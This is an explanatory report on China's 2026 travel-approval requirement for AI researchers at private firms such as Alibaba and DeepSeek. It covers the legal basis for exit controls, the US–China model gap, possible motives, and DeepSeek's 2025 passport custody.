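# China's 2026 Travel Curbs on AI Experts and the US–China Competition for AI Talent

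## How China controls who may leave, and why AI researchers matter

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that selected founders, researchers and executives at private Chinese AI companies had to get official permission before each trip abroad. The companies included the internet group Alibaba and the AI laboratory DeepSeek. The requirement applies to people on an unpublished list. It extended to private business a kind of control that China had long reserved for government officials, executives of state-owned companies, nuclear scientists and some academics.

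Most Chinese citizens can travel freely if they hold a passport and a visa. The National People's Congress' *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), in force since July 2013, commits the state to protecting their legitimate right to leave and return. Restrictions are exceptions, and they differ in who imposes them, whether border officers enforce them and what the traveller can do about them.

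### Four levels of control

The mildest control is travel reporting, which requires people to tell the authorities about a trip but not to wait for permission. Travellers therefore have no refusal to contest. The duty comes with certain jobs, especially in government. Song and Guan (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, note that some people who must report personal matters may also have to report a spouse or child who moves abroad or takes a foreign nationality. An official who fails to report risks discipline at work, but is not stopped at the border for that reason alone.

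Under passport custody, an employer or agency keeps the passport and releases it only for approved trips. Song and Guan treat this as an internal matter between an organisation and its staff. Someone who fails to hand a passport back has broken a workplace rule, and that alone creates no ban at the border. In practice, custody has much the same effect as a ban, because Article 11 of the 2013 law requires citizens to show a travel document to border inspectors, and Article 12 bars anyone without a valid one from leaving. A researcher whose employer is holding their passport therefore cannot leave the country, although no authority has issued an order. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* fairly describes the effect as "an exit ban applied informally and without judicial review". Because the arrangement is informal, the employee has no official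 decision to challenge.

Case-by-case approval means that someone in authority must agree to each trip. For public officials, that is usually their employer. An official who travels without the employer's consent commits an internal offence, as Song and Guan explain, and border officers will step in only if a competent authority has formally imposed a restriction and notified them. An employer's consent does not protect a traveller from a ban by another authority. An official whose employer refuses can contest the refusal inside the organisation, but there is no border decision to appeal against.

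The 2026 requirement for AI staff belongs at this level, but it fits awkwardly because the usual approval system is based on the discipline of public service. China's Supervision Law counts as public officials civil servants in party and state bodies, managers of state-owned enterprises, managers in publicly funded schools, hospitals and research institutes, and a few similar groups. Song and Guan add that whether someone counts depends on their actual duties. A programmer at a private AI company would not normally qualify, so the ordinary rules for officials do not explain why that programmer should need permission.

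An exit ban is a formal decision that a named person may not leave China. A court or a government department can issue one, depending on the grounds. The issuing body must inform the border inspection authorities, who will then stop the person even if they have a valid passport. Under Article 65 of the 2013 law, the issuing body must cancel the ban once the reasons for it no longer apply.

The exit ban is the harshest of these controls and has the clearest procedure. Since September 2026, a State Council regulation on exit and entry (Order 841) has in principle required the authorities to give the person written notice of the facts, the legal grounds and the available remedies, except in matters of national security or criminal investigation. A department would most likely cite national security to stop an AI researcher from leaving, so the researcher may not receive an explanation. Article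 64 of the 2013 law lets foreigners ask for administrative reconsideration, a review by the government itself, of measures such as detention and repatriation, but it does not extend that right to Chinese citizens under an exit ban. There is little independent evidence on how people fare when they challenge such bans. *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China* (Song, 2022) described the scholarship on the whole subject as scarce.

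### Article 12 and the national-security ground

Article 12 of the 2013 law is the main legal basis for keeping a Chinese citizen in the country. It has six items, and the first four are fairly specific:

1. people who have no valid travel documents, or who refuse or evade border inspection;
2. convicts who have not completed their sentences, and suspects and defendants in criminal cases;
3. people in unsettled civil cases whom a court has ordered to stay;
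4. people still within a no-exit period after a conviction for a border offence, or after another country sent them home for illegal exit, residence or work;
5. people who "may endanger national security or interests", if a competent department under the State Council, China's cabinet, decides that they may not leave;
6. people whom any other law or administrative regulation forbids to leave.

Item 5 is much broader than the items before it. Its test is what might happen in future, so a department can use it without a conviction, a criminal charge or a lawsuit. The text lets the department decide without a court's agreement. It also sets no time limit, whereas a ban under item 4 ends when the no-exit period runs out. The law's definitions cover "exit", "entry" and "foreigners", but not "national security" or "interests". A department that regarded unpublished AI methods as a national interest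 could therefore use item 5 against a researcher who had broken no rule.

Item 6 allows the government to add grounds by regulation, without amending the law. An older example is the set of regulations that implement the 2014 counter-espionage law. They allow the state security department to stop people suspected of espionage from leaving, according to *China espionage law allows entry, exit restrictions* by the state broadcaster CGTN.

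Article 89 defines exit as leaving the Chinese mainland, so these bans also cover a day trip from Shenzhen to a meeting in Hong Kong.

### What researchers know that papers leave out

A government that wants to keep technology at home usually controls goods and documents, for example by requiring an export licence for a machine or classifying a blueprint. This works less well in AI, because leading Chinese laboratories already make much of their written work public. They publish research papers and release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, including foreign rivals.

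The laboratory's remaining secrets are mostly about how it built the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the "data recipe" required by the standard definition of open-source AI. A data recipe describes what material the developers trained on and how they selected and prepared it. Without it, a competitor can run and adapt the finished model but cannot easily repeat the process that produced it.

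Some of the missing information is in internal files. Much of the rest is tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and which papers and code do not fully record. An experienced researcher remembers which training runs failed and has a sense of why. They may also know which data looked useful but made a model worse, or which early signs mean that an expensive run is about to go wrong. Papers mostly report what worked, so a competitor who learns what did not can save a great deal of computing time.

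One example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model shares a base with the company's earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in post-training, when developers refine a model after its initial training. Moonshot put substantially more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The company ran this training on hundreds of kinds of task at once, and reports that it reworked its training software so that more computing power would bring stable returns.

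Anyone can now download the resulting weights, but they do not show what the engineers changed in the software, how many attempts they made or how they balanced the tasks. Maier points out that the announcement was a launch post rather than a technical report. An engineer from the project could answer many of these questions in conversation, and could do more by joining a rival's team and helping it repeat the work.

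Chinese AI developers have also gained know-how from chip shortages. Because US export controls limit their access to the most advanced American chips, they have had to get more out of weaker or domestic ones. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, says in the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that domestic chips often use different software systems, so developers spend extra time adapting their models to each. Engineers who have done that work know where the hardware falls short and how to get around it. This knowledge would interest a competitor, or a foreign government trying to judge how well its export controls were working.

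Chinese companies have a legal reason to take such conversations seriously. Song and Guan advise technology firms to ask whether conversations, cloud storage or the use of portable devices could count as a cross-border transfer of controlled technology. They advise particular care when a core team relocates or employees leave for overseas competitors.

The argument from tacit knowledge supports controls on permanent moves better than controls on short trips. If people pass on this kind of know-how mainly by working together, a researcher will transfer little of it at a four-day conference but may transfer a lot by taking a job abroad. Someone could reveal a launch date or a planned design change over dinner, but a company could protect many such secrets with confidentiality rules and a briefing before departure. Know-how also becomes outdated quickly because a new generation of models arrives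 every few months, which weakens the case for holding anyone back for years.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

The value of a researcher's know-how depends partly on how good their laboratory is. If Chinese models were many years behind, American companies would have little reason to hire the people who built them, and Beijing would have less to guard. In late 2026 American models were still ahead, but estimates of their lead varied widely, largely because analysts measured different things.

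The smallest estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI compare models' scores. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one as of March, which Caixin Global (2026) reported as near parity. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, publishes a similar percentage. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, reported that this gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year before falling to 9% in May and 6% in June. China Daily reported that it was down to about 3% by October, after DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model. Bloomberg's figure may be based partly on LiveBench, a ranking of language models, since ChinaTechNews.com also mentions where Chinese models place in it.

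A small percentage difference can hide a large difference in ability, especially if the tests are no longer hard for the best models. The choice of tests also greatly affects the result. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, revised its Intelligence Index on 27 October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. On the new index, which combines nine evaluations of coding, science, office work and general knowledge, Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model behind Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 3%, scored 32.

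The new index relies much more on questions or answers that developers cannot see in advance (60% of it), which probably accounts for part of the change. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and its questions can end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. It compared open models with closed ones, so it is only an indirect guide to the national gap, though many of the strongest open models are Chinese. The weakness is also uneven. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among all the models that Artificial Analysis tested on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but it scored 34% on a set of scientific research tasks where the best American model scored 63%.

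Other analysts measure the gap in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back to the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached an open-weight model's score. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University gave China Daily a similar estimate of two to three months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one scale, found a longer average gap of seven months for Chinese models since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, although its data appear to end in December 2025.

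The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and also placed it behind the American frontier, by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The gap was larger in cyberattack ability. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3 in July, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

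A lag of roughly three to eight months describes 2026 better than near parity does. With a gap that small, Chinese researchers are attractive to foreign employers but still have something to learn abroad. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, and their own staff would know if they had.

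## The 2026 travel approval requirement for AI staff at private firms

Nearly everything the public knows about the travel approval requirement comes from two Bloomberg reports, published on 26 May and 28 September 2026, which relied on anonymous sources. The Chinese government has not published the rule, the approval list or the criteria for putting someone on it.

### The report of 26 May

*China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), a Bloomberg article carried by Bloomberg Law, reports that government agencies had begun restricting travel by people who do advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek and whom the agencies considered "strategically important to the country". These people now need approval from the relevant authorities before going abroad. Bloomberg attributes this to people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because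 the subject is sensitive.

*China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026), in Fortune's technology newsletter, notes that the people affected include startup founders, researchers and executives. All of them do work that someone in government has judged important to the country. Rank and employer may influence that judgment, but neither seems to decide it. An engineer who had run a major training project might well need approval to travel, while a more senior manager in Alibaba's shopping business would not obviously need it.

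This makes the requirement less predictable than the older controls on executives of state-owned companies, which are attached to the job, so an executive can learn about them before accepting it. AI researchers cannot look up the approval list and may learn they are on it only when an agency contacts them. Changing jobs may not lift the requirement, because a researcher could remain important to the country after leaving an employer.

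The requirement also goes further than travel reporting, because the authorities may refuse permission. Even if they approved every trip, they would learn of each one in advance and could ask about its purpose, and travellers could not safely promise to attend a meeting until they had approval.

Bloomberg's May report described restrictions that had already begun. Two accounts of the September report put the start at the beginning of 2026: InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which translates long passages of it into Ukrainian, and 헤럴드경제's *기술유출 막겠다고 이 정도까지?* (2026), from a South Korean business daily. If they are right, some researchers had been asking permission for months before the public heard about the requirement.

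### What remains unknown

Nobody outside the government appears to know how many people are on the list. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reported that Bloomberg's sources did not specify how widely the restrictions might apply or which roles they might affect. Nusca also found it unclear whether seniority or role determined who was restricted. "Advanced AI work" could cover only the few dozen people who direct the training of a leading model, or it could include thousands of engineers who build data systems, adapt software to domestic chips or test finished products.

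Bloomberg did not name the agencies involved. One agency may put a person on the list while another decides whether they can travel, and a researcher who wanted to contest a decision would first have to find out who made it. The reports also do not specify how long a decision takes or whether a person comes off the list after leaving sensitive work.

The biggest gap in the two reports is that neither gave a figure for trips approved or refused. The requirement is mainly a way to monitor people if the authorities approve nineteen trips out of twenty, but it comes close to a ban on travel to the United States if they refuse most trips there.

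It is also unclear what would happen to someone who left without seeking approval. A listed researcher with a valid passport and a visa could presumably board a plane unless an agency had alerted border officers or an employer was holding the passport. The authorities may have arranged one of these measures, or they may rely on researchers' fear of the consequences for their careers and companies.

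China's industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment on the May report. Reuters relayed the story the same day in *China restricts overseas travel for top AI talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, adding that it could not immediately verify it. This means only that Reuters had not found its own confirmation within a few hours. By early December 2026, there was no known official confirmation or denial of either Bloomberg report.

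The silence is weak evidence for or against Bloomberg's report. A government that keeps a list secret has little reason to discuss it. If the report was true, a Chinese company would gain nothing by denying it or by confirming a policy that its government had not announced.

### Details that other outlets added

Many outlets repeated the May report, and some changed it. The Next Web wrote that companies were asking top engineers and researchers to surrender their passports to their employers. Bloomberg had described staff needing the authorities' permission to travel, but no general surrender of passports. The passport claim may come from reports that DeepSeek held some employees' passports in 2025, or from the long-standing practice of holding the passports of academics and state employees.

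A researcher on the approval list may keep their passport at home and still need a government agency's permission to use it. A company could also hold employees' passports to stop them from travelling without approval, but Bloomberg did not report this as a general practice.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* greatly overstated the rule's scope. Its opening sentence applied the requirement to people working in AI at private firms, omitting the condition that the authorities must consider them important. Without that condition, a junior programmer at any Chinese AI startup would need permission for a holiday abroad, which nothing in Bloomberg's report supports.

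AI Productivity's *China Restricts Overseas Travel for AI Researchers at Alibaba and DeepSeek* overstates the approval requirement as a block on overseas travel and describes it as a direct attempt to stop American and European companies from poaching staff. Bloomberg's May text does not give that motive. The AI Productivity article also dates DeepSeek's R1 model to January 2026, a year too late, so it is an unreliable source for claims that Bloomberg did not report.

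These articles all draw on a single Bloomberg report, which was based on an unknown number of sources, so they add no further evidence.

### The extension to spouses and children

On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the authorities had widened the restrictions to some family members. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), published by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, gives the fullest retelling. The spouses and children of AI and chip company executives whose work officials regard as bearing on national security now need approval before going abroad, even for a short trip. Government departments had recently begun explaining the wider measures to those affected, including founders of well-known startups and heads of important companies in strategic fields such as AI.

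In InternetUA's translation, two of Bloomberg's sources said that government agencies had already told several specialists to get approval for their relatives' trips. Sources also said that Beijing planned to add more people to the list over time. The May report had concerned AI staff, so the mention of chip executives suggests that the controls were spreading to a related industry.

According to 黃, Bloomberg stressed that the measures were not a complete ban on travel by listed people and their families, and that it was unclear whether the same rule covered every family. The sources spoke of the relatives of certain executives and did not say that every listed researcher's spouse needed permission.

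헤럴드경제 reports that China had already restricted the travel of some people in critical technologies and their families. The new step was to extend these restrictions to the relatives of private businesspeople.

Restricting executives' relatives also changed the basis for restricting someone. The authorities put researchers on the approval list because of their own work, but a spouse who teaches in a primary school or a child of twelve has no model weights or training methods to give away. Any reason for restricting them must therefore depend on their relationship to the executive. The authorities might fear that a relative would carry something out of the country, that a foreign government would use the relative to put pressure on the executive, or that the whole family would leave for good.

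In *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, also for Newtalk, 吳 (2026) treats Order 841, in force since 15 September, as the legal basis for these further steps. The order fits relatives poorly because its new exit ban applies to citizens who have broken rules such as those on technology exports, and most spouses and children have not.

*中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026), from the Hong Kong newspaper Sing Tao (星島日報), includes an account independent of Bloomberg from an executive at a well-known mainland AI chip company. The executive, who belonged to a group of staff with access to secrets, said they had been under travel restrictions for several years. They needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong, but their spouse and children could still travel freely, and the children could apply to study abroad as usual.

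This account comes from one anonymous person at one unnamed company, but it fits Bloomberg's caution about families. If the company is private, such controls reached parts of the private sector well before 2026, and Bloomberg's reports describe an existing practice spreading more than a new one starting. The executive's group also seems to have been restricted because it had access to secrets, which is a narrower and clearer test than importance to the country. No further extension of the requirement was publicly known by early December.

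### What Beijing might want from the requirement

No named official has publicly explained the requirement. The closest thing to an official explanation is the State Council's statement on Order 841, a regulation on exit and entry that covers much more than AI. *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026) reports that the State Council said the order was meant to protect China's sovereignty, security and development interests. That stated purpose applies to the whole regulation and is broad enough to fit almost any motive.

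Anonymous sources, journalists and commentators have proposed four aims for the requirement: to prevent leaks of data and know-how, to protect people from theft or pressure abroad, to prevent poaching, and to catch up with the United States. These aims are compatible, and different agencies may care about different ones. The basic design reveals little about which aims matter most, because a government with any of them would start with its most valuable people and ask for advance notice of their trips. Better evidence would come from how officials use the power: which destinations they refuse, how they treat short visits compared with long ones, how long a name stays on the list, and what other measures they take at the same time.

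### Preventing leaks of data and know-how

The aim with the best support in the reporting is to keep key technology, expertise and sensitive information from flowing to the United States, though the sources are anonymous. 黃 attributes this aim to the authorities, based on a September report that cites people familiar with the matter. 헤럴드경제 gives a similar explanation from Bloomberg's sources, who said the executives face restrictions because their work is very important to national security.

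吳 goes further and writes that officials said the aim was to prevent technology from leaking through core staff or their close relatives. Other accounts of the same Bloomberg report do not attribute this explanation to officials, so it is safer to attribute it to unnamed sources. Nusca wrote that the curbs were "of course" intended to protect trade secrets, which is a journalist's reasonable inference rather than reporting.

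A travel rule could serve this aim by letting the authorities step in before a leak happens. They can ask whom a researcher will meet, tell the researcher to leave a work laptop at home, explain what not to discuss, or refuse the trip. Knowing that officials have a record of the visit might also discourage the researcher from speaking indiscreetly.

Refusing longer stays would do more to protect tacit knowledge. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, quotes Li, an analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, on the combined effect of visa restrictions, export controls, security reviews and travel scrutiny: "What stops moving is the tacit layer." Li was describing a loss, but a government that wanted to keep know-how at home would consider that result a success.

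Travel approval leaves large gaps, however, because data can cross a border without a traveller. InternetUA cites a Gizmodo report of 23 September that China's internet regulator was examining DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on suspicion of passing users' requests to Anthropic's model Claude. If they did, the data went abroad over a network, and no travel rule would have stopped it. Researchers can also talk to foreign colleagues by video call.

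If preventing leaks were the main aim, the list would include the engineers with the most tacit knowledge and could leave out a famous founder who no longer does technical work. Officials would care about almost every destination, since an American company can send someone to meet a researcher in Singapore as easily as in San Francisco. The chip executive who needed approval to visit Hong Kong fits this pattern.

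Companies would probably tighten their rules on devices, remote access and publication at the same time. People would probably come off the list some months after leaving sensitive work, once their knowledge was out of date. Relatives would matter much less, unless officials had reason to think they were carrying files or messages.

### Preventing theft or pressure abroad

Researchers travelling abroad could leak information, on purpose or by mistake. Others could also steal it from them, for example by copying a laptop during a border search or breaking into a phone in a hotel. A foreign government could also detain researchers, threaten them with prosecution or offer them a deal in exchange for information.

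The 2026 reporting offers little direct evidence of this aim. The sources in Bloomberg's two reports spoke of protecting technology and national security, and in the available accounts they do not mention danger to travellers. 吳 mentions personal safety, but only to report that outsiders guessed officials would cite it as the reason for including families. Those outsiders believed the real reason was control. The better evidence is from 2025, when the authorities reportedly advised AI leaders to avoid the United States.

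AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes Order 841 against the background of a technology race in which the US and Chinese governments had in recent months accused each other of stealing home-grown capabilities. These complaints do not show that Beijing was worried about what might happen to researchers on a trip, because a company can copy a rival's capabilities without meeting its staff.

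A travel rule would protect AI researchers from arrest abroad, for example at an American airport, by keeping them in China. The risk of detention is also a stronger reason than the risk of leaks to restrict family members' travel, because a foreign government could put pressure on an executive by detaining a spouse or child who knows nothing about AI.

If the requirement is meant to protect staff from detention abroad, the clearest sign would be that officials refuse trips to the United States, and perhaps to countries likely to extradite people there, while approving most trips elsewhere. The purpose of the trip would matter less, since a researcher faces the same risk on holiday as on business. Approved travellers might get a clean phone and laptop, and a number to call if the police stopped them.

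If protection were the main aim, one would also expect more openness, since a public travel warning would reach far more people than a secret list, and governments routinely issue such warnings. The restrictions should also loosen when relations improve. 星島日報 reports that American and Chinese negotiators held their first formal discussion of AI in New York on 20 September and agreed to talk again before the end of November. News that the curbs had spread to families came eight days after that meeting. This counts slightly against protection as the main aim, although the agencies may have made the decision well before the talks.

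### Preventing poaching

Most of the argument for this aim comes from commentators. AI Productivity states it as fact without giving a source. 吳 reports related speculation that the authorities included families to stop whole households from fleeing the country.

Bloomberg came closer to the idea in September than in May. It wrote, in InternetUA's translation, that Chinese officials had grown more worried about losing key technology and talent after Meta bought Manus, a startup with Chinese roots, in a deal that Beijing later ordered the companies to undo. This is Bloomberg's description of the officials' thinking, not a statement by one of them. 黃 adds that there is no evidence that the Manus affair directly caused the restrictions on families.

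Nusca also quotes Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, who said that "carrots are more important than sticks" in retaining talent. Ma was speaking to the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao earlier in May, before Bloomberg's report appeared, so he was talking about retaining talent in general. His remark casts doubt on whether restrictions work, but it does not show that this one was meant to retain talent.

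The requirement would make poaching harder because taking a job abroad means leaving the country. A foreign company can interview a researcher by video, but it cannot be sure when, or whether, that person will arrive, so some companies would not make an offer. The rule would not stop foreign companies from hiring Chinese researchers who already live abroad, or young engineers whom the authorities have not yet noticed.

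Restricting families makes sense under this aim. Few parents would accept a post in California if their spouse and children might not be able to join them. A researcher whose family is in China also has a strong reason to come back, so officials could approve a conference trip with less worry. Even restricting short trips is logical, since a family that leaves for a week's holiday can decide not to return.

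If poaching were the main concern, officials would care most about whether people came back. They would approve short trips without family and refuse long stays or trips with the whole family. The list would include people foreign companies were trying to hire, even if they were not very senior. It would grow after a well-publicised recruitment drive, and researchers would stay on it after resigning, when they would be most likely to move abroad.

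One would also expect Beijing to block other ways of moving staff, such as selling a company to a foreign buyer or transferring a whole team to an overseas office. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* groups the travel curbs with Order 837, the outbound-investment regulation published in June, because it restricts sending technical personnel across borders. The chip executive's family fits this pattern less well, because a company or agency determined to tie its staff to China through their families would be unlikely to let their children study abroad.

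### Catching up with the United States

The aim of catching up with the US is Bloomberg's own reading, which it did not attribute to an official or to any of its sources. Its May report opened by describing the restrictions as "suggesting an escalation" in measures meant to safeguard China's technology and "catch up to the US in a pivotal sphere". In September, Bloomberg added that China regarded leading AI and technology engineers as strategic assets, which explains why the government might want to control them but not what it hoped to gain. The official phrase "development interests" could include catching up, but it is broad enough to fit most economic policies.

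Catching up is a broader goal than the other three, and each of them could contribute to it. Stopping leaks gives rivals less help, and preventing poaching keeps the country's best engineers working at home. Catching up counts as a separate aim only if the authorities expect the requirement to speed up Chinese AI progress or slow American progress.

The requirement could keep skilled people in Chinese laboratories and out of American ones. But stopping a researcher from visiting a stronger laboratory protects what they already know at the expense of bringing new knowledge home. This is a clear drawback while Chinese models trail American ones, because the country that is behind usually has more to gain from such exchanges.

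A government that mainly wanted to close the gap would therefore judge each trip by how much it was likely to help. Officials would readily approve conferences, visits to foreign laboratories and trips to recruit returnees, and they would decide quickly to spare their most productive researchers paperwork. They would keep the list short. They would also spend heavily on computing power, research grants and offers to Chinese scientists overseas, because restricting travel does not by itself produce better models.

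The travel approval requirement appeared when Chinese models were only months behind, which is easier to explain by a wish to protect know-how than by a wish to acquire it. A government trying to catch up should allow the most travel when its laboratories are far behind and its researchers have the most to learn, while a government trying to prevent leaks should become stricter as its laboratories improve and have more to protect. However, the gap was still large enough that a government could want its engineers at home working on the next model.

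## DeepSeek in 2025: held passports and advice to avoid the United States

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and was famous outside China within weeks. By mid-March, journalists had reported that Chinese officials were advising founders and leading researchers across the country's AI industry to avoid the United States, and that DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of some of its researchers. DeepSeek was the first private Chinese AI company publicly known to restrict its staff's travel by holding passports, fourteen months before Bloomberg reported the wider travel approval requirement.

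### Advice to stay away

The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported the advice on 28 February 2025, according to a Reuters story printed in the Taipei Times (2025) on 2 March. According to The Standard's *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, officials were discouraging executives in AI, robotics and other sensitive industries from visiting the United States or its allies unless absolutely necessary. Anyone who went had to report their plans before leaving and, on their return, tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met.

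GZERO Media (2025) described warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the eastern province where DeepSeek and Alibaba have their headquarters, but there was no formal ban. The advice amounted to a request to report travel, with strong pressure not to travel at all. Founders could still decide for themselves whether a trip was necessary, whereas under the 2026 requirement an official decides.

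The Standard reports that the founder of another major AI startup cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing. Officials were thus already intervening in individual trips before DeepSeek released R1.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* presents this as a result of the advice, but the Reuters story gives no reason, and Liang rarely appears in public.

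The Journal's sources described three fears behind the advice. One was officials' concern that travellers would disclose confidential information about China's progress in AI. The requirement that travellers report on their meetings after a trip makes most sense as a response to this fear, since it helps officials find out what they may have disclosed.

The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel* reports that officials also worried American companies would obtain valuable technology by buying Chinese firms or licensing their work. Travel advice does little to prevent that, because a founder can negotiate a sale by video call. At most, it might keep founders from meeting some people who would make them offers.

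The third fear was that a foreign government would detain an executive to use as a bargaining chip in US–China negotiations.

The Decoder adds that officials were wary of highly skilled people moving abroad, which the Reuters story does not mention. Their wariness suggests that they were already thinking about poaching a year before the 2026 requirement.

### The arrest of Meng Wanzhou

The Journal compared the feared detentions to that of Meng Wanzhou, chief financial officer of the telecoms company Huawei and daughter of its founder. Canadian police arrested Meng at Vancouver airport on 1 December 2018, at the United States' request, while she was changing planes. American prosecutors accused her of misleading the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran, which could have led the bank to break American sanctions. Ten days later, President Trump said he might intervene if that helped secure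 a trade deal with China. His remark made it easy for Chinese officials to see the arrest as political.

Meng spent almost three years in Vancouver fighting extradition, nearly all of it on bail. On 24 September 2021 American prosecutors agreed to suspend the charges, and she flew home. China released two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, the same day. It had detained them within days of Meng's arrest and denied any connection, but many Western officials regarded them as hostages for her return. Beijing had therefore seen, both as a detainee's home country and as the detaining country, how a detained traveller can become part of a negotiation.

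The case helps explain why the advice covered American allies too. Canada could arrest Meng for the United States because the two countries have an extradition treaty. France also has one with the United States, so a trip to the Paris summit carried some of the same risk.

An arrest would still require a criminal charge. The most likely charges against an AI executive would be evading chip export controls or stealing trade secrets. A researcher who had no part in buying chips or dealing with American companies would face much less risk.

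China has issued public warnings about travel to the United States before, so fear of arrest does not explain why officials gave this advice privately. Zhang's *China issues travel advisory to citizens visiting the US* reports a public warning to ordinary citizens after American airport officials questioned and deported several Chinese students and workers.

### Passport custody at DeepSeek

The controls at DeepSeek were stricter. In mid-March 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* reported that executives had recently barred some of the employees who developed its AI models from traveling abroad freely. The article cited three people familiar with the company.

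Firstpost's *Why DeepSeek has banned its employees from leaving China* (2025), published on 17 March, retold the story in more detail, reporting that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent hedge fund, was holding the passports of some key employees, including research and development staff. It quoted the technology journalist Kylie Robison, who wrote that the aim was to protect information that might amount to "trade secrets or even state secrets".

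A company can decide to publish its own trade secrets, but the government decides what counts as a state secret, and disclosing one can be a serious crime. A researcher who did not know which kind of secret their work involved had good reason not to discuss it with foreigners at all.

Preventing leaks or poaching explains the held passports better than protecting staff from arrest does. Holding a passport would be a clumsy way to protect someone from arrest, because it restricts travel to every country, not just the United States. The policy also affected researchers, who, if detained, would be less useful in a negotiation than a famous founder.

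The number of people who had to hand in their passports was never confirmed. DeepSeek had about 130 employees and High-Flyer about 200, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. The reports concern only some of the staff who worked on models, so the number was probably well below 130. The Next Web later described the group as a handful, without giving a source.

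It is also unclear who gave the order. The Information's sources attributed the travel restriction to company executives, but The Decoder considered it unconfirmed whether the company or the government was behind it. DeepSeek had its own reasons to keep its researchers. When it first sought outside investment, it made investors promise not to recruit its employees or encourage them to start rival companies, according to GMT Eight's *China’s DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026).

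There are also signs of official influence. The restriction appeared at about the same time as the advice against US travel, which officials in DeepSeek's home province were helping to spread, and the mention of state secrets suggests more than a commercial concern. Management may well have acted after officials made their wishes known, but this has not been publicly confirmed. Resigning might get an employee's passport back if the order came only from the company, but perhaps not if it came from the state.

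Some later accounts treated the question as settled. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* opened by stating that the Chinese government had confiscated the passports, but two paragraphs later attributed the confiscation to High-Flyer. NDTV reported that Xi Jinping's administration had labelled DeepSeek a "national treasure", but in the opening of The Information's article, the phrase is the reporters' own description of the company's new status.

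### Investors, headhunters and dates

Two other people told The Information that the Zhejiang government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person. The Information reported on 19 February 2025 that the company was considering outside funding for the first time.

Screening addressed the fear of an American purchase more directly than travel advice did, because officials could stop an unwelcome buyer from getting a meeting. NDTV went further, reporting that the government had a direct role in deciding who could invest. Controlling meetings may give officials that role in practice, but it is not the same as approving each investment.

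In October 2026 DeepSeek raised $15 billion from two Chinese companies, the internet group Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). The deal would fit a policy of keeping foreign investors out, although DeepSeek may have preferred Chinese investors anyway.

The Zhejiang authorities also reportedly told headhunters to stop recruiting from DeepSeek. If true, this would be the most direct evidence that officials wanted to prevent poaching, and it would have protected the company from Chinese rivals as well as American ones. But the evidence for the claim is weak, since it comes from a 2026 summary by Noqta, a secondary website, that does not make its source clear.

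Like AI Productivity, The Next Web dated these events a year too late. It wrote in May 2026 that the controls at DeepSeek had begun "earlier this year", but the original reports date from February and March 2025.

Even if the travel requirement began at the start of 2026, as some accounts suggest, the authorities had most of a year to see how the restrictions at DeepSeek worked before extending a similar control to other private companies. The wrong dates make the requirement look like a hurried reaction to R1.

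### Why a company that publishes its work has secrets to guard

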